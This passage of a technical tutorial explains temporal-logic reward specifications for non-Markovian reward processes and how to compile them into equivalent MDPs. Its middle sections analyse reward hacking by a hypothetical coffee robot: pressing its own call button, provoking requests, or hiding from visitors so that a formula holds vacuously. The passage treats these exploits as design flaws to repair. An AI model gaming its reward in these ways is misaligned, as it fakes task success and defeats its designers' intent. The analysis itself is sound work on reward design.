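| *delivery* | no | no | no | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |
| *cup* | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| *cup* ∧ once *request* | no | no | no | **yes** | **yes** | **yes** | **yes** | no | no | **yes** |
| *cup* ∧ previously (¬*cup* since *request*) | no | no | no | **yes** | no | no | **yes** | no | no | **yes** |
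| $\langle \textit{true}^*; \textit{request}; \neg\textit{cup}; (\neg\textit{cup})^*; \textit{cup} \rangle\, \textit{end}$ | no | no | no | **yes** | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| *delivery* ∧ previously (¬*delivery* since *request*) | no | no | no | **yes** | no | no | no | no | no | **yes** |

The robot made two deliveries, but with *cup* ∧ once *request* it collects five rewards, because it gets one for each step during which the visitor has coffee. Replacing *cup* with *delivery* would reduce this to two here, but after a single request the robot would still be rewarded for every cup it delivers.

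The next formula should reward only the first coffee after each request, yet the robot gets a reward at step 6 without doing anything. The request at step 5 makes "¬*cup* since *request*" true, even though the visitor still has a cup. At step 6 the old cup is still there, and the formula rewards it as if it were new.

The LDLf formula is the seventh pattern in the list by Brafman and colleagues, who describe it as rewarding only the first achievement that follows the command. It avoids the false reward at step 6 because it requires at least one step without a cup after the request. Because of the same requirement, it does not reward the delivery at step 9, which came too soon after the request. Removing the separate ¬*cup* from the pattern and keeping only the starred one translates the PLTL formula exactly, including the false reward.

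Only the last row matches the two deliveries. A designer who can observe *cup* but not *delivery* can get the same result on this trace with *cup* ∧ previously (¬*cup* ∧ (¬*cup* since *request*)), which also requires that the visitor had no coffee one step earlier. Neither formula counts requests. The visitor asked at steps 5 and 8, and one delivery satisfied both requests. If two people ask before the robot arrives, the robot earns one reward whether it serves both or only one, unless the designer gives each person a separate proposition.

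### When the agent can influence the requests

So far the requests have come from outside, but suppose a request is the press of a call button that the robot can reach. If the response formula uses the lasting fact *cup*, a robot that keeps pressing the button while a full cup stands on the desk earns a reward at every step after the first press. If it starts pressing at step 0, its discounted return is $0.9/0.1 = 9$.

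The *delivery* formula at least requires the robot to deliver coffee for each reward. If a trip to the kitchen takes five steps, serving one request made at step 0 is worth $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$. A robot that presses the button again for every trip brings the visitor too much coffee and earns a reward every five steps, worth $0.9^5/(1 - 0.9^5) \approx 1.44$ in total.

Because histories can include the agent's actions, the designer can replace *request* with *request* ∧ ¬*press* to exclude requests that the robot makes itself. The new formula still includes requests that the robot provokes. A robot that spills the coffee on arrival may soon hear another request, which looks like any other in a history that records only presses, requests and deliveries. To exclude such requests, the designer would have to add propositions for spilling and for any other way of provoking a request.

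### True because nothing happened

Rewarding the condition that every request eventually gets coffee has the opposite effect. With the earlier LTLf formula for this, always (*request* → eventually *coffee*), the agent receives the reward at every step where no request is pending. The PLTL version makes this easier to see:

$$\neg\big(\neg \textit{coffee} \text{ since } (\textit{request} \wedge \neg \textit{coffee})\big)$$

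The part in brackets means that somebody asked for coffee and there has been none from that step until now. If nobody ever asks, that part is never true, so a robot that gets a reward of 1 at each step, with a discount factor of 0.9, collects a discounted total of 10 for doing nothing. If somebody asks at step 0 and the robot brings coffee as fast as it can, at step 5, it misses five rewards and its total falls to 5.9. The robot does best by avoiding requests, for example by staying where nobody can find it or unplugging the bell.

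A response formula thus makes requests valuable to the robot, and this one makes them costly. The designer can try to balance the two effects. Let *pending* abbreviate ¬*delivery* since (*request* ∧ ¬*delivery*), and use the pairs (*pending* : −1) and (*delivery* ∧ previously *pending* : $x$). A request that the robot serves after $d$ steps then has a net value of zero if

$$x\,\beta^d = \frac{1-\beta^d}{1-\beta}.$$

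For $\beta = 0.9$ and $d = 5$ this gives $x \approx 6.94$. If five steps is the best the robot can do, it has no reason to seek or avoid requests, but it still loses reward by ignoring one. But a robot that provokes a request while already holding a full cup can deliver one step later, for a net discounted reward of $-1 + 0.9 \times 6.94 \approx 5.2$.

In logic, a formula holds vacuously if some part of it plays no role in making it true. Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, developed an audit for this in reinforcement learning. The running example is Frozen Lake, a grid in which an agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole. The specification adds that if the agent ever visits a cell marked *act*, it must later visit a cell marked *reset*. Two paths reach the goal in eight moves. One passes through *act* and then *reset*, and the other avoids *act*. Both satisfy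 the specification and receive the same return.

To tell them apart, the audit makes *reset* impossible by replacing it with *false*, which turns the last clause into "never visit *act*". The path that avoids *act* still satisfies the changed formula, so its success did not depend on *reset*, while the other path fails. A policy's vacuity score is the share of its successful runs that still satisfy the changed formula. The environment may be the cause of a high score, so Bacchiani also computes the lowest score that any sufficiently successful policy could reach. In the coffee example, replacing *coffee* with *false* leaves "nobody ever asks", which a robot that hides from visitors satisfies in every successful run.

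An agent that never makes a mess has no need to clean up, and the designer of the clause may be happy for it to score highly. But a robot that never hears a request can also score highly while providing no service. The formula has the same form in both cases, so the designer has to know which situation it describes.

Bacchiani proves that another check, which is to weaken the clause, retrain and compare the policies, can fail. If the reward depends only on whether the run satisfies the formula, a path that avoids *act* is optimal both with and without the clause. Training may produce the same policy twice, or two policies that differ only in how the learner broke a tie. An audit of 173 published specifications found related problems with this kind of test.

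Vacuous answers also matter outside temporal logic. *SpecRL* (2026) trains language models to write formal specifications for programs and gives no reward for trivial ones, such as a guarantee consisting only of *true*. Without this rule, a trivial specification that passes verification could score higher than a serious attempt that fails. The rule is a precaution against what a model might learn, and Bacchiani's example shows what a learner could settle on, but neither is an observed case of an agent exploiting a temporal-logic reward.

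### Four values instead of one

A true-or-false reward treats "true for now" and "true for good" alike. De Giacomo, Favorito and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal Logic Monitoring Rewards via Transducers*, separate them with monitoring rewards. The idea comes from runtime monitoring, which checks a system against a formula while the system runs. The designer writes one formula and four numbers, and at each step the agent receives the number for the condition that currently applies:

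| Condition | True of the history so far? | Can a continuation change that? |
|---|---|---|
| temporarily true | yes | yes |
| temporarily false | no | yes |
| permanently true | yes | no |
| permanently false | no | no |

Exactly one of the four conditions applies at each step, and the formula's DFA shows which. In an accepting state, the formula is temporarily true if the DFA can still reach a rejecting state and permanently true if it can't. In a rejecting state, the formula is temporarily false if the DFA can still reach an accepting state and permanently false if it can't. One DFA is therefore enough for all four reward values, and the expanded process needs no more memory than it would for a single reward.

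Designers can also use this to check mechanically for unintended repetition. If a formula's DFA can reach a state that makes the formula permanently true, the agent can secure the reward at every step for the rest of the run. The formula once $f$ has such a state, since it is temporarily false until the first $f$ and permanently true from then on. The first-achievement formula does not, since it is temporarily false, then temporarily true for one step, then permanently false.

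Monitoring rewards also repeat. De Giacomo and colleagues prove that once a formula is permanently true or false, it stays that way in every continuation, so the agent receives the same reward at each step until the episode ends. They see this as an advantage when the episode's length is known, because the remaining total is then known early and can guide learning. But the designer has to account for the repetition when choosing the rewards. Their first example uses the condition "never $p$ or eventually $q$", with a reward of 1 when it is temporarily true, −1 when it is temporarily false and 10 when it is permanently true. Let $p$ mean that the robot enters a laboratory and $q$ that it signs the logbook. With a discount factor of 0.9, a robot that stays outside and never signs earns 10 in total. A robot that signs at step 0 earns 100, whether or not it ever goes in.

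Their version of Cliff Walking, a grid with a cliff along one edge, gives the agent −1 per step until it reaches the goal, then 1, or −100 if it falls. In the original task, a fall ends the attempt, so the agent receives the −100 only once. If the simulation kept running, the same specification would give −100 at every step from the fall onward, and the discounted penalty would total 1,000 at a discount factor of 0.9.

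The four conditions help little with the coffee requests, because the formula always (*request* → eventually *coffee*) is never permanently true or false. Another request can always arrive, and coffee can always follow. The designer can set 0 for temporarily true and −1 for temporarily false, so that an idle robot earns nothing, but this only subtracts 1 at every step from the earlier reward of 1 for temporarily true and 0 for temporarily false. In an endless run, the change lowers the value of every policy by 10 and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, so the robot still does best by avoiding requests.

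### Penalties that miss their target

Repeated rewards can be deliberate. Adalat and Belardinelli use them for safety rules. Once the agent breaks a rule, it receives a fixed value of zero or less for the rest of the episode and no other reward counts, so a self-driving car that has run a red light can't make up for it later. Penalties for single mistakes are harder to write, and two of the published specifications for Taxi seem to get them wrong.

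De Giacomo and colleagues describe Taxi with one monitoring reward for the journey and another for illegal pick-ups and drop-offs. The second uses the formula eventually *bad_action* and the numbers −10, 0, 0 and 0, in the order of the table above. Under their definition, the agent receives −10 when the formula is temporarily true. But an "eventually" formula about single states or actions is never temporarily true. It is temporarily false before the first bad action and permanently true afterwards, and the agent receives 0 in both cases, so it is never penalized. The number for temporarily true is also missing from the paper's diagram of the machine for eventually *goal*.

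If the −10 were moved to the permanently true case, the agent would lose 10 at the first bad action and at every step after it, for a discounted total of 100. The original task subtracts 10 only once for each bad action. A different proof in the paper contains a better solution. It encodes ordinary Markovian rewards with the proposition *last*, which is true only at the final step of a trace. The formula eventually (*bad_action* ∧ *last*) is temporarily true exactly when the latest action was bad, so the original four numbers work with it. In PLTL the designer needs only the pair (*bad_action* : −10).

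Adalat and Belardinelli's true-or-false version of Taxi has a similar error. It attaches −50 to always (*drop_off* ∧ ¬*has_passenger*), which is true only if the taxi has made an illegal drop-off at every step so far. A taxi that does anything else first can then make any number of illegal drop-offs without incurring this penalty. The formula also fits the paper's definition of a safety rule, so under a literal reading of that definition, the first ordinary move would break the rule and cancel all other rewards. Their graded version uses "eventually always" instead. On a run so far, this is true exactly when the condition holds at the latest step, which gives the intended penalty.

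In the Frozen Lake example, the formula "always ¬*reach_hole*" has a reward of −10, described as a penalty for falling into a hole. As printed, it penalizes the agent at every step where the agent has so far stayed out of the holes.

### Repairs and their limits

The simplest repair for a formula $\varphi$ that stays true too long is to add a first-occurrence guard, giving $\varphi$ ∧ ¬ previously once $\varphi$. The guard has to contain the whole condition. Suppose a designer wants to reward the first requested coffee and writes *coffee* ∧ once *request* ∧ ¬ previously once *coffee*. If the robot brings a cup before anybody asks, "previously once *coffee*" is true for the rest of the run, and the robot can never earn the reward. If the guard is instead ¬ previously once (*coffee* ∧ once *request*), the robot can still earn the reward after bringing an unrequested cup.

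A guard of this kind allows only one reward per run, which is too strict for recurring tasks. For those, the designer can use event propositions such as *delivery*. If the state records only a lasting fact $f$, the formula $f$ ∧ previously ¬$f$ is true at the steps where $f$ changes from false to true. The formula is false at step 0, so the agent gets no reward for a fact that was already true at the start.

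Cooldowns limit how often the agent can collect a reward. With the formula $f$ ∧ ¬ once$_k$ $f$, rewards are at least $k + 1$ steps apart, so their discounted total can't exceed $r/(1 - \beta^{k+1})$, or about 1.76 for $r = 1$, $\beta = 0.9$ and $k = 7$. This caps what a robot can gain by pressing its own call button. But the wait restarts whenever $f$ is true, even if the agent gets no reward, so a robot that delivers a cup every five steps would receive only one reward.

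Brafman and colleagues have a stricter LDLf pattern for the same purpose:

$$\langle (\neg f)^*;\ f;\ \big((\neg f)^k;\ (\neg f)^*;\ f\big)^* \rangle\, \textit{end}$$

The LDLf pattern must match the whole history, so repeating $f$ too soon even once rules out every later reward. With $k = 7$ and pills at hours 2, 6 and 20, the PLTL formula gives a reward at hours 2 and 20, but the LDLf pattern gives one only at hour 2. A designer may want a rule this strict for a dangerous overdose, but probably not for drinking coffee too often.

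The remaining fix is to reward only the finished run, using *done* ∧ $\varphi$, so that even a persistent formula is rewarded only once. Letting the agent choose when to *stop*, as Brafman and colleagues do, works for goals such as once *coffee* but causes problems with formulas that can be vacuously true. If $\varphi$ is always (*request* → eventually *coffee*), the robot can stop at step 0, before anyone has made a request, and collect the full reward one step later. If a clock ends the episode instead, the robot can't choose when to stop, but with *done* ∧ once *coffee* it earns the same reward for a cup at step 95 as for one at step 5.

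## How does extra memory make the reward Markovian again?

In the two-state process from the first section, where only the first $p$ earns a reward, one extra bit of memory is enough to make the reward Markovian. The bit is "yes" if $p$ was true at any earlier step and "no" otherwise. Updating the bit doesn't require storing the history, because it turns to "yes" one step after $p$ is true and then stays there. Combining the two states with the two values of the bit gives four expanded states.

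| Expanded state | Original state | Was $p$ true earlier? | Reward | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s'_0$ | $s_0$ | no | 0 | $s'_0$, $s'_1$ |
| $s'_1$ | $s_1$ | no | **1** | $s'_2$, $s'_3$ |
| $s'_2$ | $s_0$ | yes | 0 | $s'_2$, $s'_3$ |
| $s'_3$ | $s_1$ | yes | 0 | $s'_2$, $s'_3$ |

The history $\langle s_0, s_1, s_0, s_1 \rangle$ becomes $\langle s'_0, s'_1, s'_2, s'_3 \rangle$, and the reward at each step now depends only on the expanded state. Any standard MDP method can solve the resulting MDP.

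The bit is a very small example of a tracker, a finite memory that updates at each step and shows whether a reward formula is true now. The 1996 algorithm by Bacchus and colleagues constructs an expanded process, which is an MDP whose states pair an original state with the tracker's memory.

### What makes two processes equivalent

An expanded process is only useful if solving it also solves the original problem. Thiébaux and colleagues give a definition of equivalence that they adapted from the 1996 paper. An MDP $D'$ with states $S'$ is equivalent to an NMRDP $D$ with states $S$ if there is a mapping $\tau$ from $S'$ to $S$ that meets four conditions:

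- The initial states correspond, so $\tau(s'_0) = s_0$.
- An expanded state offers the same actions as its original, so $A'(s') = A(\tau(s'))$.
- Suppose some action can take $D$ from $s_1$ to $s_2$. Then for every copy $s'_1$ of $s_1$ there is exactly one copy $s'_2$ of $s_2$ such that $\Pr'(s'_1, a, s'_2) = \Pr(s_1, a, s_2)$ for every available action $a$.
- If $\Gamma$ is a possible run of $D$ and $\Gamma'$ a possible run of $D'$ with $\tau(\Gamma'_i) = \Gamma_i$ at every step, then $R'(\Gamma'_i) = R(\Gamma(i))$ at every step.

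In the one-bit example, $\tau$ drops the bit. The condition on transitions means that the current expanded state and the next original state determine the next expanded state, so the memory adds no randomness. Every run of $D$ therefore matches exactly one run of $D'$, with the same probability under the same choices. These two states must determine the next expanded state whichever action the agent takes, so a tracker can't remember the agent's actions unless the original states already include them. Brafman and colleagues include them by adding action propositions to each state.

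The two-state process can't serve as its own equivalent MDP. It meets every condition except the one on rewards, which would require $s_1$ to carry a reward of 1 on the first visit and 0 later. We could instead make every possible history a separate state. That would satisfy all four conditions, but the process would have infinitely many states, and an MDP has to be finite. We need a finite memory that still separates histories whenever their rewards differ, now or later.

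### Carrying a policy back

Suppose a solver finds a policy $\pi'$ for the expanded process. The agent follows it in the original process by updating the tracker as it goes and choosing

$$\pi(\Gamma(i)) = \pi'(\Gamma'_i),$$

where $\Gamma'_i$ is the expanded state that matches the history so far. Matching runs have the same probability and bring the same reward at every step, so $V_\pi(s_0) = V_{\pi'}(s'_0)$.

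If $\pi'$ is optimal for the expanded process, then $\pi$ is optimal for the original NMRDP. A policy for the NMRDP can depend on any detail of the history, including details that the tracker has thrown away. Any such policy can also run in the expanded process with the same value, since $\tau$ recovers the original history from the expanded one. In a discounted MDP with finitely many states and actions, no policy that depends on the history can beat the best policy that depends only on the present state, a standard result that *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* (2026) restates. No policy for the NMRDP can therefore beat $\pi'$, and $\pi$ has the same value as $\pi'$.

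The argument doesn't depend on PLTL. Adalat and Belardinelli prove a similar theorem for their graded rewards, showing that a policy needs only the current states of the environment and the reward monitor.

### Going back one step

Every past-time tracker relies on the identity from the first section:

$$f_1 \text{ since } f_2 \;\equiv\; f_2 \,\vee\, \big(f_1 \wedge \text{previously}\,(f_1 \text{ since } f_2)\big)$$

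It holds because "$f_1$ since $f_2$" means that $f_2$ was true at some step $j$ and $f_1$ has been true at every step after $j$. If $j$ is the present step, then $f_2$ is true now. If $j$ is earlier, then $f_1$ must be true now, and the same $j$ already made the whole formula true one step ago. The reasoning also works in reverse. At step 0 "previously" is false, so the formula reduces to $f_2$.

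The identity splits a formula into a part about the present state and a part about the history up to the previous step. Regression does this for any PLTL formula. Given a formula $f$ and the present state $s$, it produces a formula $\text{Reg}(f, s)$ that must have been true one step earlier for $f$ to be true now:

- $\text{Reg}(p, s)$ is *true* if the proposition $p$ is true in $s$, and *false* otherwise.
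- $\text{Reg}(\neg f, s) = \neg\,\text{Reg}(f, s)$.
- $\text{Reg}(f_1 \wedge f_2, s) = \text{Reg}(f_1, s) \wedge \text{Reg}(f_2, s)$.
- $\text{Reg}(\text{previously } f, s) = f$.
- $\text{Reg}(f_1 \text{ since } f_2, s) = \text{Reg}(f_2, s) \vee \big(\text{Reg}(f_1, s) \wedge (f_1 \text{ since } f_2)\big)$.

This takes time linear in the length of the formula. The rules apply from step 1 onward, because step 0 has no earlier step.

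Regression can evaluate the formula for the first coffee after a request, *coffee* ∧ previously (¬*coffee* since *request*), on the five-step trace from the first section, which has a request at step 1 and coffee at steps 0, 3 and 4. Step 3 has coffee, so the left half becomes *true*, and "previously" drops off the right half. This leaves ¬*coffee* since *request* to be checked at step 2. Step 2 has neither coffee nor a request, so regression gives *false* ∨ (*true* ∧ (¬*coffee* since *request*)), which simplifies to the same formula, now to be checked at step 1. The request at step 1 makes it *true*, so the robot earns the reward at step 3, whatever happened at step 0.

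For the coffee at step 4, regression again leaves ¬*coffee* since *request*, this time to be evaluated at step 3. Step 3 has coffee and no request, so the formula becomes *false* ∨ (*false* ∧ …), which is *false*. There is therefore no reward at step 4, whatever happened before step 3.

Working backward like this still requires a stored history. A tracker can instead store only the truth value of every subformula of $f$ at the previous step. Those values are enough to work out the current ones, because $\text{Reg}(f, s)$ consists only of subformulas of $f$ joined by "not", "and" and "or".

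### Labelling states with subformulas

PLTLSIM, as Thiébaux and colleagues call the simpler of the two translations in the 1996 paper, does this. It first labels the initial state with each subformula of the reward formulas that is true there and the negation of each that is false. It then generates the possible next states and works out their labels by regression. If a next state has already come up with the same label, the translation reuses that expanded state. There are finitely many states and labels, so the process ends.

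Thiébaux and colleagues illustrate it with a process that has two propositions, $p$ and $q$, both false at the start. While $p$ is false, action $a$ makes $p$ and $q$ true independently, each with probability 0.8. While both are false, action $b$ makes $q$ true with probability 0.8. Otherwise the actions do nothing, so a true proposition stays true. The agent receives a reward of 1 whenever $q$ is true now and $p$ was true two steps ago, which is written in PLTL as $q$ ∧ previously² $p$.

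The formula has five subformulas: $p$, $q$, previously $p$, previously² $p$, and the whole formula. PLTLSIM expands the four original states into eight. The table leaves out the whole formula because the reward column shows when it is true.

| No. | $p$ | $q$ | previously $p$ | previously² $p$ | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no | no | 0 | $a$: 1 (0.04), 2 (0.16), 3 (0.16), 4 (0.64); $b$: 1 (0.2), 3 (0.8) |
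| 2 | yes | no | no | no | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | no | yes | no | no | 0 | $a$: 3 (0.2), 4 (0.8); $b$: 3 |
| 4 | yes | yes | no | no | 0 | 6 |
| 5 | yes | no | yes | no | 0 | 7 |
| 6 | yes | yes | yes | no | 0 | 8 |
| 7 | yes | no | yes | yes | 0 | 7 |
| 8 | yes | yes | yes | yes | **1** | 8 |

When the translation goes from state 4 to state 6, both propositions stay true. Regression turns "previously $p$" into $p$, which is true in the label of state 4, so "previously $p$" is true in the label of state 6. It turns "previously² $p$" into "previously $p$", which is false in the label of state 4, so "previously² $p$" is still false and there is no reward yet. One step later, "previously² $p$" becomes true because "previously $p$" is true in the label of state 6, and the agent receives its first reward in state 8.

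Thiébaux and colleagues give the optimal policy as $b$ until $q$ is true, then $a$ until $p$ is true, then anything. This avoids state 2, where $q$ can never become true. The policy is easy to check in the expanded process. With a discount factor of 0.9, state 4 is worth $0.81/0.1 = 8.1$ and state 3 is worth about 7.11, so starting with $b$ is worth about 6.24 and starting with $a$ about 5.90. Below a discount factor of about 0.86, however, starting with $a$ is better, because it is more likely to make both propositions true at once and the time saved outweighs the risk of reaching state 2.

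In this example the best action depends only on $p$ and $q$, so the agent can act without its memory. The solver still needs the memory to compute the value of each action.

States 2, 5 and 7 are all copies of the original state in which only $p$ is true. None of them can lead to a reward, so they don't need to be separate. A more elaborate translation in the 1996 paper avoids such copies but requires extra work beforehand.

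### Memory as extra variables

PLTLSIM lists the expanded states one by one, which is impractical if the original process is already large. Designers usually describe such a process by variables, and 20 yes-or-no variables describe more than a million states. The 1997 translation by Bacchus and colleagues, which Thiébaux and colleagues call PLTLSTR, therefore works on the description without listing the states. In the description, a decision tree for each action and variable gives the probability that the variable will be true after the action, and another tree gives the reward. To express dependence on history, the designer may put a PLTL formula at any branching point of a tree. PLTLSTR adds new yes-or-no variables and then replaces each formula with a test on original and new variables.

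Each new variable, called a temporal variable, stands for a PLTL formula whose main operator is temporal. Let $P$ be the original variables and $T$ the temporal ones. The set $T$ has to meet two requirements:

- It must be sufficient for every formula $\varphi$ in the trees. This means that $\varphi \equiv b(T, P)$ for some Boolean function $b$, so the present values of the variables determine whether $\varphi$ is true.
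- It must be dynamically closed. This means that every $t$ in $T$ satisfies $t \equiv \text{previously } b_t(T, P)$ for some Boolean function $b_t$, so the values at one step determine the temporal variables at the next.

The extra variables can be the temporal subformulas with "previously" in front. For the reward *coffee* ∧ once *request*, this gives a single variable, "previously once *request*". It depends only on the previous step, and is true if *request* ∨ previously once *request* was true then. The present value of "once *request*" is *request* ∨ previously once *request*. Using "once *request*" itself as the variable would be sufficient but not dynamically closed, because a request at the current step can make it true, and the previous values don't determine whether that happens.

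The general method is to put "previously" in front of every subformula whose main operator is temporal, unless it already begins with "previously". The translation can then use the since-identity and its counterpart for "once" to rewrite any formula in the trees in terms of the variables.

The paper's worked example is once ($p$ since ($q$ ∨ previously $r$)). It has three temporal operators, and the recipe produces three variables.

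| Variable | Formula | Value at the next step |
|---|---|---|
| $t_1$ | previously once ($p$ since ($q$ ∨ previously $r$)) | $q \vee t_3 \vee (p \wedge t_2) \vee t_1$ |
| $t_2$ | previously ($p$ since ($q$ ∨ previously $r$)) | $q \vee t_3 \vee (p \wedge t_2)$ |
| $t_3$ | previously $r$ | $r$ |

The same variables determine the reward. The since-formula is true now if $q$ or $t_3$ is true, or if $p$ and $t_2$ are both true. The reward formula is true if the since-formula is true now or if $t_1$ is true, which means the since-formula was true at some earlier step. The current value of the reward formula is therefore given by the expression in the first row of the table, and $t_1$ is set to this value at the next step.

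In the trace below, $q$ is never true, and $r$ is true only at step 1. All three variables start false, because a formula that begins with "previously" is false at step 0.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| $q$ | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| $r$ | no | yes | no | no | no | no |
| $t_3$ | no | no | yes | no | no | no |
| $t_2$ | no | no | no | yes | yes | no |
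| $t_1$ | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| $p$ since ($q$ ∨ previously $r$) | no | no | **yes** | **yes** | no | no |
| reward formula | no | no | **yes** | **yes** | **yes** | **yes** |

At step 2, $t_3$ records that $r$ was true one step ago, which makes both the since-formula and the reward formula true. At step 3, the since-formula stays true because $p$ and $t_2$ are both true. At step 4, $p$ is false, so the since-formula becomes false, but $t_1$ keeps the reward formula true from then on. Giving the reward only once requires no further memory, because $t_1$ already shows whether the reward formula was true before.

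The example also contains an unnecessary variable, $t_2$. The formula "$p$ since $g$" is true whenever $g$ is, and it can't be true unless $g$ was true at some step. So "once ($p$ since $g$)" is equivalent to "once $g$", and the reward never depends on $p$. The designer could drop $t_2$ and reward $q \vee t_3 \vee t_1$. Bacchus and colleagues don't claim that their recipe adds as few variables as possible.

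### Why the variables stay correct

The 1997 paper uses the term "faithfulness" for a variable's agreement with its formula, and it requires correct values at step 0. *Planning for Temporally Extended Goals in Pure-Past Linear Temporal Logic* (De Giacomo, Favorito and Fuggitti, 2022) gives a full proof for a later version of the construction. It uses past-time formulas as goals for a planner, without rewards, but the memory works the same way. At step 0 every variable is false, as the truth conditions require. If all variables are correct at one step, evaluating the subformulas from smallest to largest gives each its correct value at that step. The next value of "previously $f$" is the present value of $f$, so all variables are correct at the next step too. By induction, they remain correct on histories of any length.

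The memory updates are the same for every action and use only the values from before the action takes effect. A planner can therefore work out the next memory without knowing which action the agent will choose or how it will turn out.

Both papers add a shortcut that breaks this argument at step 0. For "always so far $f$", they use the rule $f$ ∧ previously (always so far $f$). At step 0 "previously" is false, so the right-hand side is false even if $f$ is true. In the earlier example, the reward for a dessert after a good day is *dinner* ∧ always so far *good*. A variable for "previously always so far *good*" starts as false, and its next value is *good* ∧ *false*, so it stays false and the children never get dessert. Starting the variable as true would fix this. So would returning to the definition of "always so far *good*" as ¬ once ¬*good*, with a variable $v$ for "previously once ¬*good*",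 which correctly starts as false. The reward then becomes *dinner* ∧ *good* ∧ ¬$v$. The error affects only the shortcut, because the rules for "previously" and "since" are sound.

### When actions depend on history too

In the 1997 paper, PLTL formulas can appear in the trees that describe actions as well as in the reward tree. Suppose a coffee machine brews successfully with probability 0.9 if it was on at both of the previous two steps, and with probability 0.2 if it is still warming up. The formula previously *on* ∧ previously² *on* can go in the tree for the action *brew*. The translation adds a variable for each half of the formula, and the tree tests those variables.

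The resulting process is again an ordinary MDP. The definition of equivalence needs a small change because transition probabilities in the original process now also depend on the history. Each expanded state must reproduce the transition probabilities that apply after the histories leading to it. Bacchus and colleagues note that their 1996 method, presented only for rewards, would be easy to extend in the same way.

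### What the memory costs

Writing down the expanded process takes little computation. The recipe adds at most one variable for each temporal operator in the formulas, and it takes time at most proportional to the total size of the trees multiplied by the total length of the formulas. But each new variable can double the number of states. Ten original variables describe 1,024 states, and a reward formula with five temporal operators can raise this to 32,768.

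Bacchus and colleagues accept this growth because they intend the result for solvers that also use decision trees and group together states that don't need separate treatment. Suppose a robot earns a reward for delivering an item within five steps of an order. In bad weather, the trip may be too risky to be worth the reward. Once the solver has computed this, it can ignore the time of the order in all bad-weather states, even though the variables that track it remain. Experiments are needed to measure how much this helps in practice.

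A short formula can stand for many operators. The formula "once$_k$ $f$" abbreviates previously $f$ ∨ previously² $f$ ∨ … ∨ previously$^k$ $f$, and the recipe gives it $k$ variables. The rule about taking one pill in eight hours therefore gets 7 variables with one-hour steps and 479 with one-minute steps. Most of this memory is unnecessary. To evaluate "once$_7$ $f$", a tracker only has to store how many steps ago $f$ was last true, up to 7, or that it was longer ago. That makes 8 possible memories, while 7 separate variables have $2^7 = 128$ combinations.

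No such saving is possible for "previously$^k$ $f$", which is true if $f$ was true exactly $k$ steps ago. If $k = 3$ and $f$ depends only on the current state, the reward now depends on whether $f$ was true three steps ago, the next reward on whether it was true two steps ago, and the one after that on whether it was true one step ago. The tracker has to store all three values because each affects either the current reward or one of the next two.

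For any $k$, suppose two histories end in the same state but differ in whether $f$ was true $j$ steps ago, where $j$ is between 1 and $k$. If both continue in the same way, their rewards will differ $k - j$ steps from now. The expanded process must therefore store different memory for each, since the same expanded state followed by the same events must bring the same rewards. There are $2^k$ possible patterns of $f$ over the last $k$ steps, so a state that can be reached after any of them needs $2^k$ copies, or $k$ bits of memory. With $k = 20$, that is more than a million copies of a single state. The process with $p$ and $q$ needed fewer copies only because $p$ could never become false again.

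Decision trees don't always avoid this explosion. Bacchus and colleagues describe a reward for $q$ ∧ previously$^n$ $p$, in a process where some action is likely to make $q$ true at an unpredictable time within the next $n$ steps. To decide when to take that action, the agent may need to know at exactly which of the last $n$ steps $p$ was true. The tree for the best policy may have to grow exponentially with $n$, even though the description of the process has only $n$ extra variables.

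*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (2025) still treats adding memory to the state as the standard approach, but points out that an agent learning how the world works may also have to learn the same thing repeatedly because of the extra states. For example, a robot using a standard learning method might find out what happens when it opens a door while a request is pending, then have to find it out again for when there is no request, although the door works the same way in both cases.

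## How small can the expanded process be?

Value iteration, a standard way to solve an MDP, recomputes the value of every state on each pass, so each unnecessary copy of a state adds work. A good translation therefore merges copies where possible. Two histories can share an expanded state if they end in the same original state and every continuation the process allows would earn the same rewards after either one.

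Thiébaux and colleagues make this condition exact. Suppose the history $\Gamma(i)$ leads to the expanded state $e$. Let $\Delta$ be a finite sequence of states that starts with the present state $\Gamma_i$, and write $\Gamma(i-1); \Delta$ for the earlier history followed by $\Delta$. Then define

$$\mu(e)(\Delta) = \begin{cases} R(\Gamma(i-1); \Delta) & \text{if the process can follow } \Delta \text{ from } \Gamma_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

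The function $\mu(e)$ gives the reward at the end of every feasible continuation, including the shortest, which is the present state alone. An equivalent MDP has the fewest possible states if and only if every expanded state is reachable and no two copies of the same original state have the same $\mu$.

In the last section's example, the agent earns a reward for $q$ ∧ previously² $p$, and PLTLSIM produces eight expanded states. The three copies of the state where only $p$ is true can merge, because none of them can lead to a reward. The three copies of the state where both propositions are true must stay separate, because the first reward comes immediately in one, after one step in another and after two steps in the third. The minimal process therefore has six states.

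The "minimal" process here must keep enough history for every policy the agent might follow. A solver that looks only for the optimal policy can sometimes ignore more of that history, as in the bad-weather example from Bacchus and colleagues.

### How the minimum grows with the type of reward

A formula's length is a poor guide to the memory it needs. Thiébaux and colleagues report the size of the minimal process for four rewards over $n$ propositions, where $|S|$ is the number of states in the original process.

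| Reward | Formula | Reported size |
|---|---|---|
| all $p_i$ true together for the first time | $(p_1 \wedge \ldots \wedge p_n)$ ∧ ¬ previously once $(p_1 \wedge \ldots \wedge p_n)$ | constant × $\lvert S\rvert$ |
| the $p_i$ in a fixed order, starting at step 0 | previously $p_1$ ∧ … ∧ previously$^n$ $p_n$ ∧ previously$^n$ ¬ previously *true* | $n$ × $\lvert S\rvert$ |
| some $p_i$ followed at once by $p_{i+1}$ | (previously $p_1$ ∧ $p_2$) ∨ … ∨ (previously $p_{n-1}$ ∧ $p_n$) | $n^k$ × $\lvert S\rvert$ |
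| all $p_i$ true $n$ steps ago | previously$^n$ $(p_1 \wedge \ldots \wedge p_n)$ | $2^n$ × $\lvert S\rvert$ |

The first reward needs one bit, which records whether the goal has been achieved before. For the second, the tracker must record only how far the sequence has progressed or that it has already failed. The fourth reward can come at any time, so it needs the $n$ bits described in the previous section. The second and fourth formulas both look back $n$ steps, but the number of memory states grows linearly with $n$ for the second and exponentially for the fourth.

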